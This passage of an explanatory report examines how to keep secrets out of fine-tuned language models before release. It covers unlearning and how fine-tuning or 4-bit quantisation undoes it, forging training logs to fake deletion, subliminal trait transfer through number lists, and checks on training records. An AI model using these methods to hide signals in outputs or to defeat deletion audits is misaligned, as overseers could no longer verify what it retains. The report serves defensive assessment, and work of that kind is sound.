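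The Enron results support the warning. Before unlearning, fine-tuning on 50 examples raised the original model's score to 60.6%. It raised the retrained model's score to 13.1%, presumably because people can often guess an email address from a name. The emails gave the original model an advantage of 47.5 points. After NPO and the same amount of fine-tuning, the model kept 43.7 of those points, or 92%. Gradient ascent did slightly better in the table, but the comparison is less exact because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned that model for ten passes instead of three.

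They repeated the test on the birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors from TOFU, another unlearning benchmark. Gradient ascent cut the share of correct answers to direct questions from 42.5% to zero, and fine-tuning brought it back to 26.2%, compared with 2.1% for a retrained model. The recovery was smaller than for the emails but still serious. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment were so much harder to recover.

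RMU was the exception on the emails, at 18.3%. It also cut the score on the news articles from 27.4 to 8.4, so the model lost most of what the contractors wanted from it and was hardly worth moving.

Unlearning a fifth of the private details suppressed the other four fifths just as well, which matters for secrets that nobody has listed. After gradient ascent, direct questions recovered 0.49% of the details listed for unlearning and 0.43% of the rest. The suppression spread to details that would change the weights in similar ways if trained on, whether or not the people concerned had ever emailed each other. But fine-tuning reversed the suppression in both groups, recovering 54.3% and 54.7%.

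Chen and colleagues trace the problem to unlearning that mostly changes a model's last layers and leaves the private details in earlier ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes it instead to methods that mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's activations, which relearning restores most easily. A method that targets weaker patterns held up better in tests on hazardous knowledge and historical dates. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as retraining. An AI judge gave the method in *BLADE* (2026) 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting while staying useful, but it too did worse when its developers fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

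Fine-tuning on the forget set itself is a harsher test, but its results are harder to interpret because the model may be learning the material afresh. Testers need to measure how fast that happens in a model retrained without the forget set. Fine-tuning on related facts avoids this problem, but a model that passes this test may still retain the material. Deeb and Roger note that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering some facts might not help to recover the others.

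### Rounding the weights

A contractor could accidentally undo unlearning by *quantising* the model, a common step that stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on a smaller machine. At 4 bits per weight, the agency's 16-gigabyte model would shrink to about 4 gigabytes.

Quantising rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step. Zhang and colleagues use the formula

step = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(bits − 1)

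If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives. A change smaller than the step can survive if it crosses a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly, the chance of that is the size of the change divided by the step, which is 12% for this change at 4 bits.

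Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because large changes damage the rest of the model. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if compression rounds most weights to the same values as before unlearning, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of unlearning methods with a retain term, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. One model had to continue passages from the Harry Potter novels and was scored on how well it matched the real text. After unlearning, it scored 13.0 out of 100, close to the retrained model's 14.3, so the unlearning appeared to have worked. After 4-bit rounding, it scored 75.6, while the retrained model scored 13.6. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

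To fix this, the researchers made larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. Applied to NPO with a retain term, this kept the passages from returning when the model was quantized to 4 bits, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 57.0 to 46.1.

This test takes little compute, and the agency should run it on any unlearned model, including at the bit widths the contractors are likely to use. A pass shows only that the unlearning survives that kind of compression. For example, the activations of a model unlearned with RMU could stay thoroughly disrupted at 4 bits and still return to normal after fine-tuning.

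### Training a fresh model on the answers

Lee and colleagues found that the Korean came back quickly only in the model that had once learned it. They also trained a new model, with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs, a method called *distillation*. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen any.

The researchers then distilled models that had only gone through ordinary unlearning. The students kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers did. The result depended on the teacher, since a model on which RMU had worked poorly in arithmetic produced a student that was less resistant to relearning.

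Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They mixed its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. In a more realistic test on hazardous biology and hacking with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method improved resistance to relearning, but general knowledge fell by about 5 points.

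The agency could try something similar by distilling its unlearned model into a new adapter on the public base model. This might remove traces that the old adapter holds but never outputs, but the new adapter would learn to copy anything the old one still outputs. If the old adapter gives "Karsholt" a probability of 1 in 5, the new one may learn to do the same. The engineers would also need prompts, and if they took them from the secret reports, they would be training the new adapter on secret text. Lee and colleagues tested their method on a language, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, and their results may not hold for a single village name.

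### Why the final weights prove nothing about deletion

Suppose the unlearned model passes every test, and an official asks for proof that the engineers really removed the report's influence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights can't provide it, because the same weights can arise with or without the report. Their argument runs as follows:

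1. Each training step uses a batch of records and moves the weights by the average of the changes that the individual records call for.
2. Different batches can have nearly the same average, especially when batches are large.
3. For any step that used the report, the owner can therefore search for a batch without it that moves the weights by almost the same amount.
4. By substituting these batches in the training log, the owner gets a complete and plausible history in which the report never appears. The final weights are unchanged.

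The researchers call this *forging*. If unlearning the report means having weights that training without it could have produced, an owner who can forge the log meets that definition without changing the weights.

The second step is a matter of averages. If the changes that single records call for have variance σ², the average over b records has variance σ²/b. The chance that it lies a distance d or more from the overall mean is at most

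σ² / (b × d²)

so with large enough batches nearly all averages are close together, and substitutes are easy to find.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They drew random batches that excluded the chosen image and kept the batch whose effect was closest to that of the original step. With batches of 1,000 images, the error in the weights was about one part in a million. A checker has to tolerate some error, because different hardware gives slightly different results even when the log is genuine.

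The experiment covered single steps in one small model, and Thudi and colleagues accept that a stricter checker might catch their forgeries. Substitutes would also be harder to find for an unusual report in a small batch. But even if forging is hard, weights don't include a record of how they were produced, so anyone shown only the weights has to take the owner's word for it.

The argument is about a model's history, which matters most to someone with a legal right to deletion. An official who applies a content test, such as ODNI's, needs to know what the model would reveal. The weights are useful evidence of that, but mainly when they show that information remains. If a model ranks a randomly chosen canary first among 10,000 names, some other training history could in principle explain the result, but that is implausible. A low rank is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, as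 the relearning and rounding results show.

### Evidence that an owner can manufacture

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an owner can prove only that they followed a particular procedure, which someone else must be able to check. Several researchers have looked for an easier kind of proof.

Users could mark their own data with a hidden trigger that makes the model behave oddly, then check whether the trigger still works after they ask for deletion. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest owner can game such checks. Their own audit tests the deletion procedure itself over many runs, which makes it harder to game in this way and partly meets Thudi and colleagues' demand. But it doesn't show that the owner applied that procedure to the model about to be moved.

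*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues against using a retrained model as the standard, because outsiders can't inspect it and an owner might produce outputs that pass the comparison without deleting anything. It proposes a standard based only on observable outputs, which would be easier to audit. But Lee and colleagues' bilingual model shows what such a standard can miss when the recipient has the weights.

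Tiwary and colleagues want an owner to be able to show a user that a deletion happened. They measure how far unlearning has lowered a text's log-probability, averaged over its tokens:

gap = average of [ln p(token) under the original model − ln p(token) under the unlearned model]

If the gap is large for the forget set and near zero for the retain set, the owner has some evidence that the unlearning worked. Some unlearning methods don't produce a clear gap, so the researchers train the model directly to have one. They aim for a gap of 6, which makes each forgotten token about 400 times less probable on average.

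The method then uses the gap to filter answers. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects the draft if the gap is too large. This works well on the paper's benchmarks, partly because most answers come from a model that unlearning has not damaged. But the system needs the original weights, with everything they retain, so the agency could not send it across the boundary. The proof of deletion also relies on a number that the owner trained the model to produce. It shows that the owner has trained a second model to score the forgotten text lower, but the original model still drafts the answers.

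Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that would prove which computation an owner ran on which data. Even these methods would need some control over where the data came from, since an owner could run the computation correctly on forged batches.

### What unlearning adds for an adapter

The agency has a much simpler option than most companies do, because it can discard the adapter and train a new one from the public base model. Leaving out the depot's report and the fifty radar reports would be exact unlearning of those 51 reports. The new adapter would still be trained on the other 74,949 secret reports, but the same is true of an adapter altered by unlearning.

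Unlearning needs the same list of 51 reports as retraining does. It saves only the computing time for one adapter, which is small compared with the time needed to train a large model from scratch, and testing the unlearned model properly could easily use up the saving. Deeb and Roger's test alone involves repeated fine-tuning at several settings. Unlearning also suppresses related secrets that nobody listed, but the Enron results suggest that a recipient with the weights could recover most of them.

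Unlearning may still be worth doing in some cases. If a retention rule requires the agency to destroy most of its archive, it won't be able to retrain later, so it could unlearn a sensitive report while it still has the text. If a contractor supplied a merged model without the base weights or the training records, there may be no adapter to discard. And if a deployed model starts outputting the depot's name, unlearning can reduce the leak through queries within hours while engineers prepare a replacement.

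Once a copy of the weights has crossed the boundary, sending a corrected version can make the deleted data easier to recover. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that use the difference between an original and an unlearned model to reconstruct the deleted records, and *TRACE* (2026) cites work on extracting data even after exact unlearning. A recipient who kept the first version could compare the two and see which village the agency had tried to remove.

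## Retraining from a checkpoint that never saw the data

The agency can train a new model without the secrets instead of trying to remove them from the old one. Under a *clean-checkpoint policy*, engineers go back to a checkpoint saved before any sensitive training, train it only on data approved for the receiving side, and release the result. For the agency, that checkpoint is the public base model, and the approved data might be 20,000 unclassified documents, such as manuals, forms and the unclassified paragraphs of secret reports. The new model would probably be less useful than the old one, which was trained on 75,000 reports.

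### Three premises

The argument for releasing the new model has three premises:

1. The checkpoint is clean.
2. Everything the engineers trained it on afterwards is approved for the receiving side.
3. No other path carried information from the protected side into the model.

If all three are true, the weights would have been the same whatever the secret reports contained, which is noninterference. Nobody would need to attack the model or list the secrets.

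The agency can check the first premise by downloading the base model again. This may be harder for a hospital or vendor whose "base" model has passed through several teams. The second premise depends on reviewers, who can read the documents but may miss a paraphrase. Even if they miss nothing, the model might infer the depot's location from approved tanker bookings.

The third premise is the most likely to fail, because the engineers already have a model on the protected side trained on the agency's work, and using it to help build the new one would save them a lot of effort.

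### Text written by the protected model

The old adapter has learned the agency's formats and abbreviations, so engineers could use it to write thousands of invented reports. They could then remove anything that looks secret and train the new adapter on the rest.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much synthetic text reveals about the data used to train the model that wrote it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on film reviews or news articles, then had it write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. Their simulated attacker saw only the synthetic texts and checked whether they resembled a particular record. This test distinguished records planted in the training data from unused ones with an AUROC of 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. The researchers planted each record more than once, so these scores may overstate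 the risk to a record that appears once.

Synthetic text leaked less than the model itself. A canary had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the text as through the model. If that ratio held for the agency, the radar fault, which appears in fifty reports, would be about as exposed through synthetic text as a secret in six reports would be through queries to the model.

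The form of a secret also matters. Very strange canaries were easy to detect in a model but had little influence on the text it wrote. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unpredictable ending, roughly the form of "The reserve fuel is at Karsholt", left clearer traces.

### Learning from the protected model's probabilities

Engineers could also use distillation, with the old adapter as the teacher and the new one as the student. They would run the approved documents through the teacher and train the student to match its probabilities. The student would then read only approved documents, but the probabilities would come from weights that the secret reports changed.

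Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They trained teachers on 5,500 private records, distilled them into students using 5,500 other records from the same collection, and ran membership tests on the students to identify the teachers' private records. The AUROC reached between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. The split was random, so a score well above 0.5 suggests that information came through the teacher. But the tests identified few records with confidence, identifying an average of 6% to 7% of private records at a 5% false positive rate on students from the GPT-2 family.

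A student can even learn answers that the teacher memorised but that were missing from the student's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, assigned random points to three classes, so a model could learn a point's class only by memorising it. They trained a teacher on all the points and students on 60% of them, then tested the students on the rest. Students trained on only the correct classes scored about 30%, no better than guessing, while those trained on the teacher's probabilities scored about 50%. In an arithmetic experiment, students recovered all the held-out answers. With enough probabilities, a student can reconstruct the teacher's whole function, including the parts that handle memorised cases. These were small models, and nobody has to query a large language model in a way that would reveal its whole function.

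Long passages seem to transfer much less often. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found 1,955 passages that a 12-billion-parameter teacher had memorised and an ordinary small model had not. A distilled student of the same small size reproduced only 18 of them. Students that trained on text written by the teacher inherited 2.7 times as many such passages as students that matched its probabilities. The low rate of transfer is somewhat reassuring for the agency, especially because these students had also trained on the original data, and the new adapter would not. But the test counted only exact copies of 50 tokens, so it would have missed something as short as the name of a village.

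A teacher model can pass on secrets it never trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher scores every token, sometimes with reference material in its prompt. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaky Students* that the student's new answers could reveal which records the teacher had in its prompt. An engineer who used the clean base model as a teacher with secret reports in its prompt could therefore pass information from those reports to the new adapter.

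### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Reviewing the teacher's text may not help, because a trait can pass through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
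3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, and they offered a mathematical reason. Let Δ be the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights. A student that starts from the same base takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on some text. If Δ is also small, and the loss is the squared difference between the outputs, then

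step · Δ = η × (size of the difference in outputs)² ≥ 0

Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher along Δ, whatever the text is about. A model with a different base uses its weights differently, so the result doesn't apply to it. The agency's two adapters share a base, so they are at greater risk.

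Starting the student from a different base model reduces subliminal learning but doesn't reliably eliminate it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many student models on numbers generated by teacher models with favourite animals. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any untreated student, typically by 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, typically by 0.8 points. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities acquired its preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites other work in which traits passed between models when the prompts covered many subjects.

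Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at intermediate adapter widths, disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the student's instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues saw transfer even with all the weights fine-tuned, though in a much smaller model. The agency can't use either result to rule the effect out, because its adapter has a width of 16, which is in the range where Nief and colleagues found transfer.

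These two studies mostly transferred a preference for an animal, which thousands of examples can each reinforce slightly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) extends the effect to seven more tasks, but a depot's location that the teacher learned from a single report is much harder to pass on by accident. Still, a three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, so two of them could encode one village out of 10,000.

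*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) points out that standard checks of the training data wouldn't catch the hidden signal. An official should therefore treat anything the protected model writes or scores, even a list of numbers, as sensitive data.

### Files that only look clean

Sensitive training can also enter through the checkpoint. Suppose an engineer merges the old adapter into the base model for a demonstration and saves the result as "base-v2". A year later, a colleague trains a new adapter on base-v2 and plans to release only that adapter. Its file contains no copy of the old adapter, but every training step depended on what the old adapter had learned, so the new one is not independent of the secret reports.

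The agency can catch this by subtracting the public weights from those of base-v2. If base-v2 were clean, every difference would be zero.

Smaller files need checking too. A model comes with a vocabulary file, which lists its tokens as readable text. If engineers added frequent words from the secret archive so the model could process them faster, the file might contain codenames that anyone could read without running the model. Test questions, example prompts and training logs can expose secrets in the same way.

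### What a choice can carry

Engineers may train several models on approved data and then use the secret reports to pick the best. Their choice reveals something about the secret reports, even though none were used in training.

The amount has a strict limit. If the engineers choose one of 100 finished models, the choice can convey at most

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

Naming one village out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so even an engineer who deliberately used the choice as a code couldn't convey the full location. More generally, choosing among N models can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret by a factor of at most N. Suppose someone who sees the choice can guess the secret with probability p. Someone who doesn't see it could pick one of the N models at random and guess as if it had been chosen. They would pick the model actually chosen one time in N, so they would succeed with probability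 at least p/N.

With 10,000 equally likely villages, choosing among 100 models raises the chance of a correct guess to at most 1%. If satellite photographs have already narrowed the search to twenty villages, the limit is useless, because picking one of twenty takes only 4.3 bits, less than a choice among 100 models can carry. In either case, an honest choice would reveal far less than the limit, because the depot's report is one of 75,000 and would almost never change which model scored best.

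If engineers test a model on the secret reports, adjust one of two settings, and repeat this twenty times, their choices can convey up to 20 bits about the reports, because there are about a million possible sequences. Choosing the training documents can convey far more. A selection of 2,000 documents from 20,000 could carry about 9,400 bits, enough to name 700 villages. Nobody would encode village names this way by accident, but an engineer might well use the old adapter to find the approved documents that most resemble the secret archive. If most of the selected documents were about radar in bad weather, a recipient who identified them could guess that the archive covers that subject too.

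The agency can avoid nearly all of this by using only approved data to choose documents and settings. If it wants to compare the finished models once on the secret reports, it should fix the list of models beforehand and record how many there were.

### Showing the history to someone who was not there

An official who didn't watch the training needs evidence that the engineers followed the policy. The simplest evidence is a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The official can hash the public base model and confirm that the result matches the hash of the checkpoint in the engineers' records. Hashes of the 20,000 documents can show that the engineers' list matches the one the reviewers approved.

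A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what anyone did with it, so engineers also keep a log of each step and sign it with a cryptographic key. The signature shows that someone with the key vouched for the log and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the log was true when they signed it.

The official could check the log by repeating the training, but the result won't match exactly. Processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small differences grow over thousands of steps. A dishonest engineer could therefore blame rounding for some mismatches that were actually caused by a false log.

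Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check. The trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier applies three tests:

- The trainer must derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document then changes the entire order. This makes it hard to search for substitute batches, as in the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues.
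- A model remembers best what it has just read. For each stretch of training, the verifier compares the loss on a sample of its documents with the loss on unused ones. The gap should jump at the checkpoint that follows.
- The verifier repeats any suspicious stretch and measures

error = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints / average distance that the two runs moved the weights

In their main experiments, on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the first two tests needed 1% of the data and used about 1.3% as much compute as training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a similar check for a model developer who promises to use only a public trust's data. The verifier normally has to see the data and weights, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how a sealed computer could run the checks while the verifier holds only hashes. Cryptographic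 proofs of the entire computation would be stronger, but in 2023 Choi and colleagues considered them too slow to be practical.

### Forged and incomplete records

An engineer who wants to pass off the old adapter as clean could present real checkpoints from a clean run followed by checkpoints from the secret run. Choi and colleagues detected this because the weights jumped where the two runs were joined and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier documents. Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth out the jump also failed, because they showed no trace of training on real documents.

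Hidden additions are much harder to detect, because the memory test can't check for a document that the verifier doesn't have. When Choi and colleagues added unreported data to one stretch of training, the test did not detect it. Repeating that stretch revealed the addition, even when the extra data made up only 5% of the stretch, but the verifier has to know which stretch to repeat. A verifier who repeats three of 18 stretches at random has a one in six chance of including the right one. The researchers accept that their method would miss a modest addition in a few places.

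The agency needs to rule out this kind of addition because the depot's location is in a single report. The agency's training run is short enough to repeat in full, but one extra report among 20,000 might change the weights less than rounding errors do.

A log can correctly list every document yet omit that the old adapter wrote some of them or helped an engineer choose the rest. A proof of training establishes which inputs the engineers used, but the third premise is partly about where those inputs came from.

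The agency can avoid much of this by training the adapter on the receiving side instead of moving the trained model there. The receiving side is allowed to hold all the approved documents, so its own staff can download the base model and do the training. Only the documents, the code and a short list of settings cross the boundary, and a reviewer can read all of them. Nobody has to certify 84 megabytes of weights or prove how they were produced. Text written by the old adapter could still carry a hidden signal across, so the reviewers also need to know who or what wrote each document.

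### Designs that keep a clean copy

An organisation that expects to move a model later can prepare for it. The agency could train one adapter on approved documents, freeze it, and then train a second on the secret reports:

model on the protected side = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The agency can release the first adapter, B₁A₁, by itself because engineers finished training it before using any secret reports. If they had trained both adapters together, or the secret one first, the approved adapter would have adjusted to what the other had learned. A second adapter takes almost no storage, but the contractors get none of the improvement from the secret reports.

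Another option is *retrieval*, which keeps the secret reports in a document library instead of the weights. The agency can then move the model and leave the library behind. But on the protected side, the model has to read the relevant reports again with each question, and five passages of 500 tokens would add 2,500 tokens each time. Retrieval also supplies facts more readily than habits, so it may not teach the model to draft like the agency's staff. And if engineers later train the model on its own logged answers, they put information from the library into the weights.

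Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo*, a larger modular model. It is a *mixture of experts*, which contains several parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a *router* that decides which experts process each token. Each data owner trains one new expert on private data alongside a frozen public model, and contributes only that expert. Deleting the expert and its row in the router withdraws the data.

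The researchers combined a 7-billion-parameter public model with seven such experts, on subjects such as news, code and mathematics. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks.

The full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. A smaller version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to run as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the data apart also reduced accuracy somewhat. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a conventional mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together, with about twice as much computation, scored 51.5.

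Deleting an expert may also leave a trace of its owner's data. In an optional last step, engineers tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data, using a classifier trained on the private data to find them. The router's remaining rows therefore depend slightly on data that the owner later withdraws. An agency that wants strict separation should skip this step, which would lower the average score by about one point.

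An expert that stays in the model can leak its training data. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents and recovered 1.6% of them from a model trained on that data alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included. A public model that had never trained on the collection produced 0.1%. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners who contribute an expert trained on sensitive data. The agency has the simpler choice of not moving its secret expert across the boundary.

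### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models because they were built on improperly obtained data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did so in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from data taken from Facebook users.

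The best-known order concerns Everalbum, a photo storage company. In announcing the settlement, the FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 order gave Everalbum ninety days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the improperly obtained data. The company also had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had calculated from the photos, according to the World Privacy Forum. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* adds that Everalbum had to submit a compliance report after a year, which the FTC promised to publish. Later orders covered Amazon's Ring cameras and an education company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

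These orders follow the inheritance rule. They applied to a model whether or not photos could be extracted from it. On their plain wording, unlearning wouldn't help either, because the company would still have developed the model partly from the data. The company could comply by retraining from a checkpoint that never saw the data, but probably not by distilling the old model.

However, the FTC's reason for the rule doesn't apply to secrets. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Taking away a wrongful gain makes sense even if the model reveals nothing. The agency that holds the secrets obtained its reports lawfully and wants to prevent disclosure.

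Enforcement also depends heavily on companies' own reports. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 without a fine. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos, twelve years after receiving them. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) adds that the company told a member of Congress it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) that deletion orders often fall short because many parties handle an AI system, and an order to one company may not reach the others.

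The FTC may use the remedy less in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, Law360, 2026) reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures". The article also quotes him as saying that all options remained open.

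## How release offices weigh the evidence

The FTC could order companies to delete models without asking what the models retained. An office that controls exports has a harder job because it may have to decide whether to release a model that learned from sensitive records, using tests that can't prove the model is safe.

Evidence is *sufficient* if it shows that the remaining risk is low enough for a particular release. How low depends on who will have access, what kind of access they will have, how bad a single disclosure would be, and whether the owner could take the model back. The same test results can therefore justify one release but not another.

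### Harm, benefit and time

Suppose that moving the fuel depot model would save the agency $1 million over the model's useful life, and that a leak of the location would force it to build a new depot for $100 million. Counting only money, the release is worthwhile if

chance of disclosure < benefit of release / cost of disclosure = 1%

A clean result on 200 canaries doesn't meet this limit, because it rules out only extraction rates above about 1.5%. A clean result on 300 would just meet it, but only for that attack. If a new depot cost $10 million, the limit would be 10% and 30 canaries would be enough. If the archive held twenty secrets as costly as the first depot, the limit for each would be 0.05%, and the agency would need about 6,000 canaries.

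The length of exposure also matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody publishes an attack that would extract the depot's location. If contractors can only query the model, the agency can switch it off when the attack appears. If they have the weights, the risk lasts as long as the fuel stays at Karsholt. Although the model is obsolete after two years, the chance of such an attack over twenty years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

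Real offices don't have such neat figures. The comparison also fails when the person harmed gets none of the benefit. For example, a hospital can't subtract the harm of exposing a patient's HIV status from its own savings.

### What research facilities ask for

Staff at trusted research environments save effort on ordinary exports by sorting results by type. "Safe statistics" need almost no checking, while staff check "unsafe" ones, such as tables of counts, every time. Regression coefficients, which describe how one quantity varies with others, are safe in practice. A trained model might seem safe too, because it looks like a regression with many more numbers.

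*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) explains to facility managers how a trained model can carry data out of a secure environment. Some models contain training records as part of their normal design. A support vector machine, for example, sorts new cases by comparing them with stored training records, so a researcher who exports one may take patients' data out without realising it. A dishonest researcher can also hide data in a model file, and staff have no established way to look for it.

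The first detailed review of the problem came from an eight-month British project that ended in September 2022. Its public summary is GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), and DARE UK (2022) published the full version, which has about forty recommendations. A project that followed the main ones would go roughly like this:

1. Researchers and the facility discuss the risks before the project starts. The committee that approves it considers where the model will go afterwards and in what form.
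2. The facility sets aside part of the data and never gives it to the researchers.
3. The researchers train the model. If it has enough parameters to memorise records, they add protection such as differential privacy.
4. Facility staff run several simulated attacks, using the data they set aside for comparison, and someone with machine-learning expertise interprets the results.
5. The organisation legally responsible for the records approves the way the facility does these checks.
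6. The facility keeps a snapshot of the software that produced the model, so that an auditor can reproduce it.

The second step provides the hold-out that the agency with the fuel depot no longer has.

GRAIMATTER also developed "safe wrappers", code that researchers add to their programs that helps them train safer models. SACRO-ML, a later software toolkit, checks the settings before training and runs simulated attacks on the model afterwards. GRAIMATTER recommends running these attacks even on models trained with wrappers or differential privacy, though such models are more likely to pass.

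If a facility keeps the model and only answers queries, it can watch for suspicious patterns, such as many requests with nearly identical data. If someone else will run the query service, DARE UK recommends a contract that sets out each party's responsibilities, and an independent test of the query limits. It also recommends treating synthetic data as personal data, which fits Meeus and colleagues' finding that synthetic text can reveal which records a model was trained on.

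### No agreed pass mark

The tests do not establish what score is good enough for release. A test might show a 40% chance that a certain attack would identify somebody, but GRAIMATTER found that safe thresholds vary with the data and the type of model. It therefore left facilities to choose their own combinations of checks and acknowledged that every judgement about release is partly subjective.

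Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as harm. According to Ritchie and colleagues, computer scientists measure how often an attack is right, while people who run research facilities worry about anyone *thinking* they have identified a person, rightly or wrongly. The insurer in the earlier example would flag one or two real patients and about ten other people. A computer scientist might report this as a weak attack, but a facility manager would worry about all of the roughly dozen people flagged, because the insurer now believes they have HIV.

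The recommendations have so far had a limited effect on the kind of model that concerns the agency. Ritchie and colleagues reported in 2023 that real-life trials had begun, but they left out large language models, which they considered less suited to these facilities. A hospital with a model tuned on clinical notes can follow the same steps but has to work out its own thresholds.

Release office staff can spend much longer checking a model than a table, because a researcher may export hundreds of tables but only one finished model. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that a facility could allow only its most trusted researchers to train models, or require researchers to show that a particular piece of code produced the file they want to export. The second measure would make it much harder to hide records in the weights, because an auditor could run the code and compare the result with the file.

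### Foresight

The best-known British case is Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. An earlier version was trained on data from 1.4 million patients in London, according to Real World Data Science (2025). King's College London describes a trial in two NHS trusts. The national version used de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports over 10 billion events in the training data, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, between November 2018 and December 2023.

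NHS England planned to keep the data and the trained model in its secure environment at all times, and the companies that supplied the computing power could not see either. Even so, Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told reporters that with rich health data it was very hard to give "100 per cent certainty that somebody couldn’t be spotted", as quoted by ZME Science.

The project stopped for a different reason. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June 2025 that family doctors' leaders hadn't known the project was using GP records collected for Covid-19 research. They asked NHS England to pause it and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. According to the Royal College of GPs, its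 chair was concerned that the project was using data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

The doctors were asking whether anyone had permission to train the model at all, so even perfect results on every extraction and membership test wouldn't have resolved their complaint.

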